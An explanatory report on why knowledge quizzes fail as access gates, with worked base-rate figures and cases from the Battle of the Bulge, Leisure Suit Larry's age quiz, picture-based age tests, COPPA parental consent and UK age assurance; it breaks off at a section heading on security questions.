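# Knowledge tests as access gates, and why they fail to separate the people they are meant to separate

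## How a test of knowledge can separate two groups

A gate is any check that a person must pass to get access to something, such as a building, a bank account, a computer game or a pilot's licence. The owner of a gate usually cares about a trait that nobody can see from outside, called the target trait. For example, the owner may want to know whether the applicant is an adult, a human rather than a program imitating one, the real holder of the account, or a person of good faith. Owners often use a knowledge test, in which they check what the applicant knows or can solve and take a right answer as a sign of the target trait. Insiders are the people the owner wants to admit, and outsiders are those the owner wants to keep out.

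In the Book of Judges, the men of Gilead guarded the fords of the Jordan after a battle and made each traveller say the word *shibboleth* to identify their enemies, the Ephraimites, who pronounced its first consonant differently. In 1987 the makers of a computer game quizzed players on trivia that they expected only adults to know. Websites use CAPTCHA puzzles to keep software out, and a more recent idea is to quiz people before an AI model helps them with hazardous science. Each test uses knowledge or ability as a proxy for another trait, so its accuracy depends on how closely the two are correlated.

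### Secrets, personal history and general knowledge

The owner of a gate can give insiders a shared secret, such as a password, and later ask for it. Outsiders can only guess the secret unless someone leaks it, and the owner can change it at will.

The owner can also ask about the applicant's personal history, such as the name of a street where they used to live or the size of an old loan, and compare the answer with a record. The applicant knows these facts from experience rather than from being issued them, and nobody can replace them if they leak.

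A test of general knowledge or skill relies on something anyone could learn, such as facts about baseball, the law of the air, or how to read distorted letters. The owner is betting that insiders happen to have learned it and outsiders have not.

This report covers only tests of personal history and general knowledge. It leaves out passwords, which have their own large literature in computer security and involve little inference, because the owner knows who received the secret. In practice, the kinds of test can mix. On D-Day, Allied soldiers challenged each other with "flash", and the right reply was "thunder". The reply was a shared secret, but it also begins with a sound that German lacks, so a German who had overheard it might still have trouble saying it.

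### Pass rates and base rates

A knowledge test can wrongly keep out an insider, which is a false rejection, or let in an outsider, which is a false acceptance. How often each error happens depends on *t*, the share of insiders who pass, and *f*, the share of outsiders who pass. Dividing *t* by *f* gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a pass indicates that someone is an insider. A ratio of 4 means an insider is four times as likely to pass as an outsider. If the ratio is 1, passing is no evidence of which group someone belongs to, however hard the questions were.

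The owner also needs the base rate, *b*, which is the share of outsiders among everyone who tries the gate. Of the whole crowd, a fraction b·f are outsiders who pass and a fraction (1−b)·t are insiders who pass. The share of outsiders among those admitted is therefore

b·f / (b·f + (1−b)·t)

Suppose 1,000 people apply and 50 of them are outsiders, so b is 5%. Insiders pass 80% of the time, so the test admits 760 of the 950 and wrongly turns away 190. The table shows how the results change as the outsiders get better at the test.

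| Outsiders' pass rate | Likelihood ratio | Outsiders admitted | Insiders admitted | Outsiders' share of those admitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 4 | 10 | 760 | 1.3% |
| 40% | 2 | 20 | 760 | 2.6% |
| 80% | 1 | 40 | 760 | 5.0% |
| 100% | 0.8 | 50 | 760 | 6.2% |

If 20% of outsiders pass, the test cuts their share from 5% to about 1.3%. In odds, there are 19 insiders for each outsider before the gate, and multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 4 gives 76 for each outsider after it. If 80% of outsiders pass, their share stays at 5%, and the owner could do as well by turning away one person in five at random. The 190 insiders who fail are then excluded without reducing the outsiders' share.

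The last row, where the gate makes matters worse, can occur in practice because outsiders have a reason to prepare and insiders usually don't. Isaac Asimov based a 1980 short story on this reversal. A wartime suspect gives himself away as a German spy by recognizing an allusion to the third verse of "The Star-Spangled Banner", which native-born Americans do not know.

The 1.3% is a share, and ten outsiders still got in. If one outsider is enough to do serious damage, the owner should look at the number admitted rather than the share. The share also depends on the base rate, which is the proportion of outsiders among the people tested. If the same test is given to a crowd that is half outsiders, it admits 100 of them alongside 400 insiders, so one admitted person in five is an outsider.

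When 20% of outsiders pass, the test rejects 40 outsiders and 190 insiders. More than four in five of the people it turns away are therefore people the owner wanted to let in, even though the test has a respectable likelihood ratio.

### Three ways to fail

Sometimes the two groups know much the same things. There may have been a real gap when the owner wrote the questions, but outsiders learn and insiders forget, so *f* drifts towards *t*. Or there may never have been a gap, because the owner guessed wrongly about what outsiders know.

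A test can also fail when one group knows far more than the other, because an outsider can get the correct answer from another person, a reference work or an AI model. The test then measures access to help. If everyone has help, both pass rates rise towards 100% and the likelihood ratio falls towards 1, whatever each group knows.

Better questions and stricter invigilation cannot fix a test if the knowledge it measures does not track the trait it is meant to detect. An exam on handling a poison may measure knowledge of safe handling perfectly well, but a poisoner can still study for it. A question about baseball separates people who follow baseball from people who don't. It helps show which army a man belongs to only to the extent that following baseball coincides with which side he is on.

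Each of these failures leaves the two groups' pass rates too close together, so an owner who has only the pass rates cannot tell which failure is the cause.

### The sentries' questions in the Ardennes

American soldiers improvised a knowledge test in December 1944, during the Battle of the Bulge. The battle began on 16 December, when the German army attacked through the Ardennes, the wooded hills of Belgium and Luxembourg. As part of the attack, Hitler had ordered Otto Skorzeny, an SS commando officer, to send English-speaking men in American uniforms behind the American lines. They were to scout the bridges over the river Meuse, cut telephone lines and give false directions.

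Few of Skorzeny's men could have passed for Americans in a long conversation. About 2,000 soldiers volunteered, but only ten spoke fluent English and a few dozen more could manage simple talk, according to The National WWII Museum's *Operation Greif*. Hugh Cole counted 150 English speakers in a brigade of about 2,000, evidently by a looser standard, in a chapter of the US Army's official history that the Sons of Liberty Museum reproduces as *The 1st SS Panzer Division's Dash Westward, and Operation Greif*. Skorzeny put the best speakers into a special unit. Its instructors taught them American ranks and drill, and sent some of them to prisoner-of-war camps to practise on captured Americans.

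Skorzeny sent out nine teams, 44 men in all, but believed that only six to eight of the teams really got behind the lines. By his count eight men failed to return, while the National WWII Museum says only one team came back. Skorzeny's figure fits better with the histories of the individual teams, several of which reported to him or to other German headquarters afterwards. Other German units also sent out small patrols in captured uniforms, and cold infantrymen put on any American coat they found, so more than 44 Germans wore American clothing, though nobody knows how many more.

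The Americans believed there were far more. One team, posing as military police (MPs) at a crossroads, had sent an entire infantry regiment down the wrong road. Members of a captured team told interrogators that Skorzeny meant to seize General Eisenhower, the Allied supreme commander. This was a rumour from their training camp, and Cole reported no evidence of such a plan in the Sons of Liberty Museum chapter. Eisenhower's security staff still confined him to his headquarters at Versailles.

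Sentries on the roads could no longer rely on papers or passwords to tell friend from foe. The commandos carried forged papers. The passwords kept changing, and thousands of genuine soldiers had lost touch in the retreat with the units that would have told them the new ones. So the sentries asked about things they thought any American would know: state capitals, presidents, film stars and baseball. Omar Bradley, who commanded the Twelfth Army Group, wrote in his memoirs that "a half-million GIs played cat and mouse with each other" whenever they met on the road.

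Bradley had to prove his nationality three times. One sentry asked for the capital of Illinois, and when Bradley correctly answered Springfield, the sentry insisted it was Chicago. Another asked where the guard plays on a football team's line, and Bradley knew. A third asked who was then married to the actress Betty Grable. Bradley didn't know, but the sentry, delighted to have stumped a general, let him through. A strict marker with the same answer key would have stopped Bradley at two of the three checkpoints, once for the sentry's mistake and once for his own. Getting through therefore depended on the judgement of cold, frightened soldiers as well as on the questions.

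Other officers had less luck. On 20 December MPs arrested Brigadier General Bruce Clarke, who was directing the defence of the town of St Vith, after he placed the Chicago Cubs in the American League (they play in the National). *“Like hell!” the MPs Replied*, Andrew Knighton's popular retelling in War History Online, puts his detention at five hours. A private who recognised Clarke kept quiet because he thought his own password was out of date and feared the MPs would lock him up too. One of the MPs got Clarke's autograph before letting him go. The British field marshal Bernard Montgomery also spent several hours at an American checkpoint after trying to drive through it.

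The best-documented case is that of Captain Remple, a military intelligence officer. Hymel, who wrote up the memories of Remple's interpreter Frank Cohn, describes how the two men got lost near Dinant and asked an American lieutenant for help. The lieutenant had just heard that Germans were coming his way in American uniforms. He asked Remple for the fifth general order, one of the standing rules for sentries, and Remple did not know it. Remple also did not know who had won the World Series, and he could recite the national anthem only as far as "by the dawn's early". Then the team's other interpreter, a German-born farmer, ran up with his rifle and asked in a strong accent what was going on. Cohn, a Jewish refugee who had left Germany in 1938 and was by then an American citizen, answered truthfully that he came from Germany. The lieutenant's men held the team in the cold for seven hours,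 until a few telephone calls settled the matter.

Remple failed because the knowledge being tested did not track the trait it stood for. He was a loyal American officer with a poor memory for songs and, it seems, no interest in baseball. Borrowed answers were not much of a risk, since a man held at gunpoint on an open road cannot look anything up. The gap in knowledge between the two groups was probably wide, because most of the commandos would presumably have done badly on questions about the World Series.

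Even so, the base rate worked against the sentries. Forty-four infiltrators among Bradley's half-million soldiers comes to about 1 in 11,000. Suppose that every German failed the questions and that 99% of Americans passed. Questioning everybody once would then have stopped 44 Germans and about 5,000 Americans, so that fewer than one in a hundred of the men under arrest would have been German. With ten times as many Germans the figure would still be only 8%. And soldiers faced questions at one crossroads after another. If a man has a 99% chance of passing each time, and each time is independent of the last, he has nearly a 10% chance of failing at least once in ten checkpoints. (The chances were not really independent, which made things worse for men like Remple, who would have failed on baseball everywhere.)

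The actual pass rates can't be recovered. The histories record the embarrassing false rejections because generals were involved, but no one has published a count of Germans who failed a trivia question. The fear behind the questions also led American troops to shoot dead two of their own men on 20 December, mistaking them for infiltrators. Another such mistake killed two more on 2 January.

The histories do describe how the Americans caught two of the commando teams, and general knowledge played no part in either capture. At Aywaille, on 17 or 18 December, MPs stopped three men in a jeep who could not give the password. They found explosives and wads of counterfeit money in the jeep, and German army pay books on the men. Near the Meuse, other MPs arrested four men who could not produce a valid trip ticket, the form that authorised a vehicle's journey, and found German uniforms under their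 American ones.

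## The adult trivia quiz in Leisure Suit Larry

Sierra On-Line, a Californian software company, wrote a fixed set of trivia questions for its 1987 game *Leisure Suit Larry in the Land of the Lounge Lizards*, which it sold on floppy disk. Every player faced the same set, whereas the sentries in the Ardennes had made up their questions as they went along. The game is a sex comedy about Larry Laffer, a 38-year-old virgin in a white polyester suit who spends a night looking for women in a city called Lost Wages. Its designer, Al Lowe, was a former school band teacher whose previous work included Disney games for children.

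To screen for adults, the game asked players their age and then gave them a short quiz with four possible answers to each question. Players could miss one question but had to try again if they missed more, according to Roberts and Lowe (1990) in *The Official Book of Leisure Suit Larry*. A player who reviewed *Leisure Suit Larry in the Land of the Lounge Lizards* on MobyGames said there were five questions and complained that they came back every time the game started.

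One question asked who Martha Mitchell was, and the choices included "a famous author" and the correct answer, "the outspoken wife of an Attorney General". Her husband John was Richard Nixon's attorney general, and she became famous for telephoning reporters during the Watergate scandal of the early 1970s. Someone aged 35 in 1987 had been 20 at the time and would almost certainly have heard of her, while a 13-year-old boy had not been born. Another question was "Who starred in Bedtime for Bonzo?" The answer is Ronald Reagan, who played opposite a chimpanzee in the 1951 film. Reagan was president in 1987 and comedians had joked about Bonzo for years, so an adult could know the answer without having seen the film.

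In 1987, questions like the one about Martha Mitchell divided players somewhere in their mid-twenties rather than at 18, so many legal adults couldn't answer them. A player who turned 18 that year was two or three when the Watergate burglars broke in.

### Why Sierra wanted a quiz

Sierra was not under any obligation like today's age-assurance rules to include the quiz. Roberts and Lowe attributed the idea to Ken Williams, the company's co-founder, who feared bad publicity and wanted at least some screening of players. Lowe gave a more lighthearted account in an interview with Robin (2010), *Damn, I wish I'd done a better job!*. He thought the game contained nothing that teenagers didn't already know about. He recalled that the marketing staff liked the suggestion that it was "so nasty that there had to be some sort of test", and he went along because the questions gave him room for more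 jokes.

The computer game historian Jimmy Maher (2015), in *Leisure Suit Larry in the Land of the Lounge Lizards*, describes the questions as an office amusement, with nearly everyone at Sierra contributing one or two. He also explains why the game was a risk for Sierra, which was known for the family-friendly *King's Quest* series and got about a third of its revenue through Radio Shack, a conservative electronics chain that would not stock *Larry*. The quiz let Sierra say in public that it was doing everything reasonable to keep minors away. It protected the company's reputation and advertised the game as naughty, and it could do both even if it kept no children out.

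Another of Williams's policies may have done some of the screening. Sierra did not make games for the Commodore 64, the cheap home computer with the most active teenage following. Its main market was the much more expensive MS-DOS machine, whose owners tended to be older. That would have reduced the share of minors among potential players before anyone took the quiz, although, as Maher notes, many teenage boys suddenly became interested in the computer in their parents' home office.

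### Fewer right answers, a tamer game

The first sequel had a "filth level" setting instead of a quiz. The setting started at clean, and Roberts and Lowe cheerfully gave Sierra's excuse that anyone who saw something filthy had turned it up.

*Leisure Suit Larry III* (1989) brought the quiz back, "to keep Sierra's lawyers happy" according to the same book, and combined it with the idea of levels. Destructoid's *The Memory Card .59* describes how it worked. The player chose one of four age bands (under 12, 13 to 17, 18 to 25, or over 25) and then got five questions that someone of that age should be able to answer. A player who claimed to be between 18 and 25 got questions suited to someone born around 1968. Five right answers unlocked everything, and each mistake hid a little more. In an early scene Larry looks through binoculars at a woman undressing in a window, and the lower the player's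 score, the further down she pulls the blind. Players who admitted to being under 18 got the censored version.

Even a player with no right answers could play, so a false rejection did much less harm. An adult who knew nothing about the pop culture of the day missed only some pixelated nudity. The drawback of the age bands was that a 15-year-old who claimed to be 18 got questions meant for people only a few years older, whose music and television he probably knew a good deal about.

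### Did it keep children out?

The evidence consists of a few memories and one historian's judgement. The strongest support for the quiz comes from the Destructoid writer, who was between 13 and 15 when *Larry III* came out. He restarted repeatedly, always got at least one or two questions wrong, and did not see the uncensored game until he was older. He calls himself proof that the feature worked. His memory is not perfect, since he also says that the earlier games had no age check, although the first one did.

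Others got in by persistence. Robin remembered spending hours with friends trying to pass the quiz, which they enjoyed almost as a game. A reader who commented on Maher's article recalled sneaking into a friend's father's office at 10 or 11, where the two boys got "pretty good" at getting through by trial and error. When the father caught them, he sat down and played too. Maher adds that some children waited for familiar questions to come up again, and others went to encyclopedias and libraries. An older brother or a parent could also have supplied answers. Lowe joked to Robin that a lot of children learned a lot of history this way.

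Unlimited retries make a quiz like this much worse at separating adults from children. With five questions, four options each and one mistake allowed, someone guessing blindly passes once in 64 attempts. But many of the wrong answers were obvious jokes, and a child who can rule out two options each time passes about 19% of the time. An adult who knows four answers in five passes about 74% of the time, so a single attempt separates the two fairly well, with a likelihood ratio close to 4. After ten attempts, the child has an 87% chance of having passed at least once and the adult is practically certain to have passed, so the ratio falls to about 1.1. These figures assume that the child learns nothing between attempts, but the quiz appeared every time the game started, which gave him regular practice.

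The memories are also a skewed sample, because people who write about *Leisure Suit Larry* decades later mostly managed to play it, and children who gave up after ten minutes have little to write about. Maher judges that the quiz was "moderately but hardly comprehensively effective" even before Wikipedia. That seems about right, but he had no pass rates to base it on either.

The clearest evidence of false rejections comes from outside the United States. The MobyGames reviewer, who was not American, struggled with questions about US presidents, sportsmen and actors. Guinness World Records' *First "adult" graphic adventure videogame* calls the questions "USA-centric". A Dutch reader of Maher's article recalled being baffled by them at about 12, when the quiz was supposed to stop him, but he got in with a hidden key combination that skipped it. Another reader says that later copies sold in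 his country came with a printed slip giving the combination. If he remembers correctly, the distributor had given up on the quiz because it was stopping adults who had paid for the game. Like the American sentries, Sierra's staff had written questions about what people around them knew.

### Why the questions aged

The quiz tested when a person was born. In 1987 that was a fair substitute for testing whether they were an adult, but it becomes a slightly worse one each year. Suppose that answering a question requires remembering news from 1973, and that people remember the news from about the age of ten. The youngest people who can answer it were 24 in 1987 and 52 in 2015, and are 63 in 2026. A 40-year-old and a 12-year-old would now both fail because they were born too late to remember 1973.

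Alex (2015), in *Game 55*, replayed the 1991 remake of the first game and was asked about Elizabeth Taylor, Joan Rivers and Ronald Reagan, who had all died by the time of the replay. One reader of that post, who was over twenty, recognised nobody in the first two questions. Maher, well past eighteen, found some of the original questions very challenging. According to Bevi (2022), in *Leisure Suit Larry in the Land of the Lounge Lizards (Sierra On-Line)*, players now need Google unless they were born in the late 1970s or early 1980s. If those dates are right, the people best placed to pass today were ten or younger when the game came out, and so were among those Sierra meant to keep away.

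One of the quiz's answers went out of date in 1994, when police arrested the football player O. J. Simpson for murder. Superjump's *Al Lowe Reflects on Leisure Suit Larry* describes a question about Simpson whose right answer was "no one to fool with" and whose wrong answers included "under indictment". Lowe now calls the question an eerie premonition on his website, where he has also posted all the questions with their answers.

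New trivia questions would not have helped Sierra against search engines. A child today can look up Martha Mitchell in a few seconds. The Destructoid writer, who loved the idea of the quiz, conceded that it could not work now that Google exists, but still suggested a question about who won an Oscar for *Gladiator*.

### Labelling pictures to prove adulthood

In *Regulating Access to Adult Content (with Privacy Preservation)*, Renaud and Maguire (2015), two computer scientists at the University of Glasgow, tried to make the idea work with pictures. Like Sierra, they assumed that adults have lived longer and picked up more from the media. They wanted something stricter than a box where visitors declare their age, but without the loss of privacy of handing over a credit card or a fingerprint. They chose pictures over written questions because a picture is harder to type into a search engine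 and people remember images better than words. A visitor would see a handful of images, type in a name for each, and count as an adult after naming enough of them.

In a pilot, 74 adults and 60 minors tried to label 104 images of celebrities, politicians and events. Adults got 54 right on average and minors 24. Renaud and Maguire kept the 16 images that at least three-quarters of the adults and at most a quarter of the minors could name, and tested them on 33 new people. The system classified 23 of 24 adults and eight of nine minors correctly. The researchers put little weight on this result because the sample was tiny and participants had stated their own ages. They found that famous people worked better than famous events. The best images showed someone whose fame had peaked 15 to 20 years earlier and who had occasionally returned to the news.

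In the much larger main study, the researchers looked for usable pictures by showing random selections from 481 images to 1,382 pupils aged 11 to 13 at two Scottish schools and to 219 adults. Even the adults could not name the vintage cars. Only 44 images met the new standard of being named by at least half the adults and no more than a fifth of the children. The researchers then applied artistic filters to these images until Google's image search no longer recognised them.

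Then 869 children of the same ages and 356 adults, many of them students at the university, took the test itself. Each person saw five images that counted and an easy one to keep the children from getting discouraged. People who got four right passed as adults. Those who got three right saw a second set and needed a total of six out of nine to pass. Afterwards, people saw the same pictures without the filters and could change their answers.

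With the clear pictures, only eight of the 869 children passed, but only 154 of the 356 adults (43%) did. With the filtered pictures, 0.3% of children and 34% of adults passed. Renaud and Maguire also calculated how many children and adults would have passed with the clear pictures if the pass mark had been lower. The likelihood ratios in the last column follow from their figures.

| Pass mark | Adults who pass | Children aged 11–13 who pass | Likelihood ratio |
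| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 5 | 86% | 30% | 2.9 |
| 2 of 5 | 72% | 9% | 7.9 |
| 3 of 5 | 52% | 2.9% | 18 |
| 6 of 9 | 43% | 0.9% | 47 |

The gate would have been nearly unusable even with a ratio of 47, which is extraordinarily high for a knowledge test. If 50 of every 1,000 visitors were children, it would have stopped nearly all of them, but also about 540 adults.

Much of this follows from the design. If an adult has an even chance of naming each picture, independently of the others, the rule of four out of five, or six out of nine, passes only about 28% of adults. It passes under 1% of children who can name one picture in five. Surprised by the adults' results, the researchers showed 20 of the images to paid online workers, who named 49% of the clear ones. The adults in the study did about as well, averaging 2.6 out of five, so the images were hard.

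Some adults recognised a face but could not name it. Eight comments described this problem, and one participant admitted to looking up the surname of the actress Lisa Kudrow. Adults also took significantly longer than children on the filtered pictures, which may mean that others were searching too. Renaud and Maguire had already dropped the idea of a time limit, because a web search takes no longer than typing an answer from memory.

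The 99% success rate with children applies only to 11- to 13-year-olds. The researchers chose that group because they considered it the most vulnerable, but it is also the easiest to tell apart from adults. A 17-year-old would presumably score much closer to the 18-year-old students, who barely remember the period when the best images were most popular.

A determined child could also send a picture to an older friend or sibling, or post it online. Renaud and Maguire expected children to set up communities for swapping answers. They suggested making people wait longer after each failed attempt. The pictures had a strong Western bias, and people with poor sight would need a different test. Somebody would also have to keep replacing the images as the people in them became less famous and search tools improved, and the researchers acknowledged that the supply of famous people was finite.

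## Questions that only a parent should be able to answer

Many apps for young children still contain a small test that adults should pass and children should fail. Apple calls these tests parental gates and requires them in every app in the Kids category of its App Store. Apple's *Design safe and age‑appropriate experiences for your apps and games* defines them as "adult-level tasks" that a user must complete before continuing. They must appear before purchases and before links that lead out of the app, such as links to a social network. Apple gives a sum and a question as examples.

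The Kids category has three age bands: 5 and under, 6 to 8, and 9 to 11. Few eleven-year-olds will fail a sum that nearly every four-year-old fails, so the likelihood ratio of the same task can be very high in one app and close to 1 in another. The Week's *YouTube Kids tries to block 12-year-olds with 2nd-grade math questions* made this complaint about YouTube Kids, whose oldest age setting was 8 to 12. The app checked for an adult by asking a single-digit multiplication question, which American children start learning to answer at about seven or eight.

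Nobody seems to have published a study of how many children pass parental gates, and the nearest evidence is indirect. *Mobile Apps for Children's Health and Wellbeing* (2023), a review of such apps, describes prompts like "Grab a parent!" and "Verify you are an adult!" but does not test them on children. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026) notes that children often get around all kinds of parental controls.

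A gate can be useful even if a determined child could pass it. Apple suggests a spoken prompt for children who cannot yet read, so that they know to involve a parent. For a five-year-old who has tapped on an advert by accident, an instruction to fetch an adult may be enough, however easy the sum is. For purchases, Apple also offers a check that does not depend on knowledge. Ask to Buy sends the child's request to the parent, who approves or refuses it.

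### Parental consent under COPPA

American law uses a harder knowledge test for a more serious decision. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires operators of websites and apps to get a parent's consent before they collect, use or disclose the personal information of a child under 13. It applies to operators whose website or app is aimed at such children and to operators who know they are collecting their data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, writes the detailed rule, which lists acceptable ways of getting consent and lets companies propose new ones. Any method must be "reasonably calculated, in light of available technology", to make sure that the person consenting is the child's parent.

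In the summer of 2013 Imperium, a company that sold data-checking services to market researchers, asked the FTC to approve a method that included knowledge-based authentication, which tests people on their personal history. The questions are often called "out-of-wallet" because, as the FTC explained when it announced its decision, the answers can't be found by looking through someone's wallet.

Center for Digital Democracy (2013), an objection from an American non-profit organisation, describes how Imperium's system worked. A child who wanted to join a website gave a parent's name and email address. The parent received a message with a link, then entered a name, address, date of birth and the last four digits of a Social Security number. The system checked that the parent's address matched the child's and that the parent was at least 16 years older. If it could not verify the Social Security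 digits, it asked multiple-choice questions about details such as past addresses and phone numbers.

The questions were therefore a fallback, and they tested only part of what the FTC wanted to know. Correct answers indicate that the person is a particular adult. The evidence that this adult is the child's parent came from their shared address and the gap in their ages, but an aunt or a lodger could also meet both conditions.

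### What the FTC asked, and what it accepted

FTC staff asked Imperium for any testing it had done, any studies of such questions, and any analysis of whether children could answer them. Imperium (2013) replied that it processed millions of records a month and that its clients reported "a very high level of accuracy". It pointed out that big companies such as the credit bureau Experian used similar questions. It gave no error rate and described no trial with children. Outsiders could not judge the questions either, because Imperium asked the FTC to keep them confidential as trade secrets.

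The Center for Digital Democracy objected that none of Imperium's examples involved children posing as adults, and that a question that protects financial data does not necessarily show that someone is a parent. It also accused Imperium of quoting the FTC out of context. The agency had called such questions helpful alongside a parent's app store account and password, but had not called them sufficient on their own.

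PRIVO, which runs an FTC-approved COPPA compliance programme, thought that the questions were already in wide use and that the FTC could add them to its list, but without endorsing one company's product (PRIVO, 2013). It called them intrusive and annoying for parents and expensive for operators. It also objected that Imperium's system would put every family through a heavy identity check, even when a child only wanted a newsletter. Imperium had said it would compare a parent's stated address with the location of their internet connection, but PRIVO doubted that this would help. If parent and child appeared to be in the same place, the parent might be sitting beside the child, or there might be no parent involved.

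The FTC approved the method on 23 December 2013 and explained why in a three-page letter to the company, *Imperium, LLC Proposed Verifiable Parental Consent Method Application* (2013). Banks and credit bureaus had used such questions for years, and the letter cites a market report that put their use at 30% of financial institutions and 40% of mobile payment businesses. A council of federal banking regulators and an international standards body had endorsed them. There was also evidence that the questions worked better when a company used several, generated them afresh and chose answers that other people could not reasonably know. The FTC concluded from this that the method was reliable enough to identify parents, and said in a footnote that the objectors had not persuaded it for these reasons. It did accept PRIVO's point about products, so the approval covers the method and any company may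 use it.

Most of this evidence concerns how many businesses used the questions or how well the questions kept out adult impostors. The FTC rightly asked whether a child could answer them, but it approved the method without finding out.

### The two conditions

The approval stood outside the text of the rule until April 2025, when FTC (2025), a set of amendments to the COPPA rule, added it as one of the listed methods. The amended rule took effect that June, and most of its provisions became binding on companies in April 2026. It sets two conditions:

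- The process must use "dynamic, multiple-choice questions". There must be "a reasonable number of questions with an adequate number of possible answers", so that "the probability of correctly guessing the answers is low".
- The questions must be hard enough that a child "age 12 or younger" who lives in the parent's household "could not reasonably ascertain the answers".

"Dynamic" means the system generates the questions for each person instead of using a fixed set like Sierra's quiz for *Leisure Suit Larry*, which players could memorize. The rule does not give a number for "low" or "adequate".

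Several commenters supported the addition. The one objection the FTC discusses came from kidSAFE, which also runs an approved compliance programme and backed the method in general. It wanted the FTC to drop the requirement that correct guesses be improbable, because the wording seemed to require a system designed to fail at getting consent. The FTC replied that the answers should be difficult for a child to guess, but that this did not make them difficult for a parent to give. That is right in principle, but only pass rates for parents and children could show whether a given set of questions is hard for children without being hard for parents.

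In the same document, the FTC responded to a commenter who claimed that children under 13 now use debit cards, another accepted way for a parent to consent. The FTC said the commenter had cited no data showing this, but it also had no data on how children under 13 do on knowledge questions.

Operators may rely on an exchange of emails or text messages only if they do not disclose the child's information, because the FTC thinks a child is more likely to impersonate a parent with those methods. Knowledge questions have no such restriction, so a company can pass a child's data to others once someone answers them correctly.

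### Why the test may work on young children

Questions of this kind have done badly against fraudsters, as the next section describes, but fraudsters are adults with money to gain and stolen records to consult. The COPPA rule is meant to keep out children aged 12 or younger, who are usually on their own. Passing gets them an account on a game or a website. They are unlikely to buy stolen data for that, and they may well give up when asked about an old loan.

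A child who impersonates her parent lives with that parent. A stranger would need to find a record of the family's last house, but a 12-year-old may have lived there. Suppose the system asks four questions with five possible answers each and requires four correct answers. A child who guesses blindly has a 1 in 625 chance of passing. If she knows two of the answers because she remembers the addresses, her chance is 1 in 25, and if she knows three, it is 1 in 5.

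Suppose also that 1,000 people attempt the questions, that 100 of them are children posing as parents, and that 80% of real parents pass. If each child knows two answers, four children pass alongside 720 parents, so children make up about 0.6% of those who pass, compared with 10% of those who tried. If each child knows three, 20 pass and the share is 2.7%. Even that would be respectable for a knowledge test, although the 180 parents who fail would have to use another method. These figures are invented, and nobody outside the companies has the real ones. Neither the FTC's letter of 2013 nor its explanation of the provision in 2025 gives an error rate for children, and no one else seems to have published one.

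Older siblings are an obvious weakness. The rule requires only that a child of 12 or under be unable to find the answers, so questions that a 15-year-old brother can answer still comply. He remembers more of the family's addresses than a younger child does, and he may be glad to help. He doesn't need parental consent, because COPPA covers only children under 13.

Leaked data weakens the test more slowly. Young children are unlikely to look for a parent's leaked records, but each leak lets other people find out more of what the parent knows.

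AI models can instantly answer a multiplication or general knowledge question, and most children have access to one. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that British children use chatbots more than adults do, and that about two-thirds of adults use them. If a children's app asks for the answer to a sum, any child who can type the question can get it from a chatbot on the same tablet. A question about a parent's old loan is harder, because a general-purpose model has no reason to know the facts about a private person, though an assistant connected to the family's messages and files might. How often children use AI to pass either kind of gate is unknown.

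COPPA's gate also protects only children whom an operator recognises as children. Sites with a mixed audience may ask visitors their age and seek consent only for those who identify as under 13. Some commenters wanted the FTC to require more than a visitor's stated age. The FTC declined in 2025, saying it lacked evidence on the costs and benefits.

### Why knowledge tests are missing from the British list

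The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023 instead requires pornography sites and some other services to check the user's own age, using methods that are "highly effective" at telling whether someone is under 18. The communications regulator, Ofcom, decides what that means in practice.

The 5Rights Foundation, a British charity concerned with children's rights online, counts tests of capacity or knowledge as a form of age estimation. Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance* (2025) lists seven methods that can be highly effective: bank records, photo ID, estimating age from a face, checks by mobile phone operators, credit cards, digital identity services, and estimating age from how someone has used an email address. It rules out ticking a box or typing a date of birth, payment cards that minors can hold, and terms of service that merely forbid children to enter. Knowledge tests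 are on neither list. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), published in July, kept the same seven methods.

Ofcom says its list is not exhaustive, so a website could in principle adopt a quiz. It would have to show that the quiz was accurate in laboratory tests, robust in real use, reliable and fair. Ofcom has not applied these criteria to knowledge tests, but the picture test by Renaud and Maguire, which turned away most adults, suggests that a quiz would do badly. Nobody tried that test on 17-year-olds, whom websites must also keep out under the British rules, and its Western bias makes it less fair. Robustness looks like the worst problem, since Ofcom expects services to guard against workarounds that children can easily use, and a child can look up the answers with a search engine or chatbot.

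Ofcom did consider a method related to the American questions, when the credit bureau Equifax and the location-checking firm GeoComply asked it to accept checks against credit records. In its statement of January 2025, Ofcom refused to list these checks because they do not usually establish that the details belong to the person entering them. It left room for using them alongside a stronger method. Knowledge-based authentication tries to establish that the details belong to the user by asking about things only the right person should know. Ofcom's objection therefore applies to it less directly, but would apply in full to anyone who got the answers from someone else.

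Apple and the trade association techUK also asked Ofcom to accept verified parental consent. Ofcom answered that a parent's consent can prove that a user is a child, but the absence of consent does not show whether a user is an adult. The American method would therefore not transfer to the UK even if it worked perfectly.

Since then British policy has moved further towards documents. In June 2026 the government announced that it would bar under-16s from certain social media services, and it expects the ban to start in spring 2027. In October, Ofcom's *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026) set out how the ban could be enforced. Telecompaper's *Ofcom recommends photo ID needed for social media age checks* names four methods: facial age estimation, banking checks, digital ID and photo ID. The Canadian law professor Michael Geist pointed out in *Ofcom Did the Work Canada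 Plans to Skip* (2026) that all four depend on photo ID, either directly or as a backstop, because age estimation works poorly for younger users. These checks will also wrongly reject some people. Ofcom expects that 16- and 17-year-olds without valid photo ID will need to take action, though they are old enough to be let in.

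## Security questions and credit-history quizzes

Banks, email providers and government agencies have used questions about personal history to keep impostors out of other people's accounts. They have asked these questions in two ways.

When setting up a security question, a new user picks one such as "What was your mother's maiden name?" and types in an answer, which the website stores. If the user later forgets the password, the website asks the question again and compares the two answers. The designers expected the account's owner to remember the answer easily, because it came from their own life, and expected a stranger not to know it. The website checks only whether someone can repeat what the account holder typed earlier, not whether the answer is true.

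Credit-history questions need no registration, so an agency can ask them of someone it has never dealt with. The three nationwide American credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, compile files on people from lenders, phone companies, utilities and public records. *Data Protection* (2019), a report by Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office, explains that a bureau turns a person's file into multiple-choice questions about lenders, mortgages, past addresses or credit cards. The agency's website shows the questions to the applicant and sends the answers back to the bureau for marking. The agency decides how many questions to ask and how many the applicant must get right. This method assumes that only the real person knows what is in the file.

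### What acquaintances could guess

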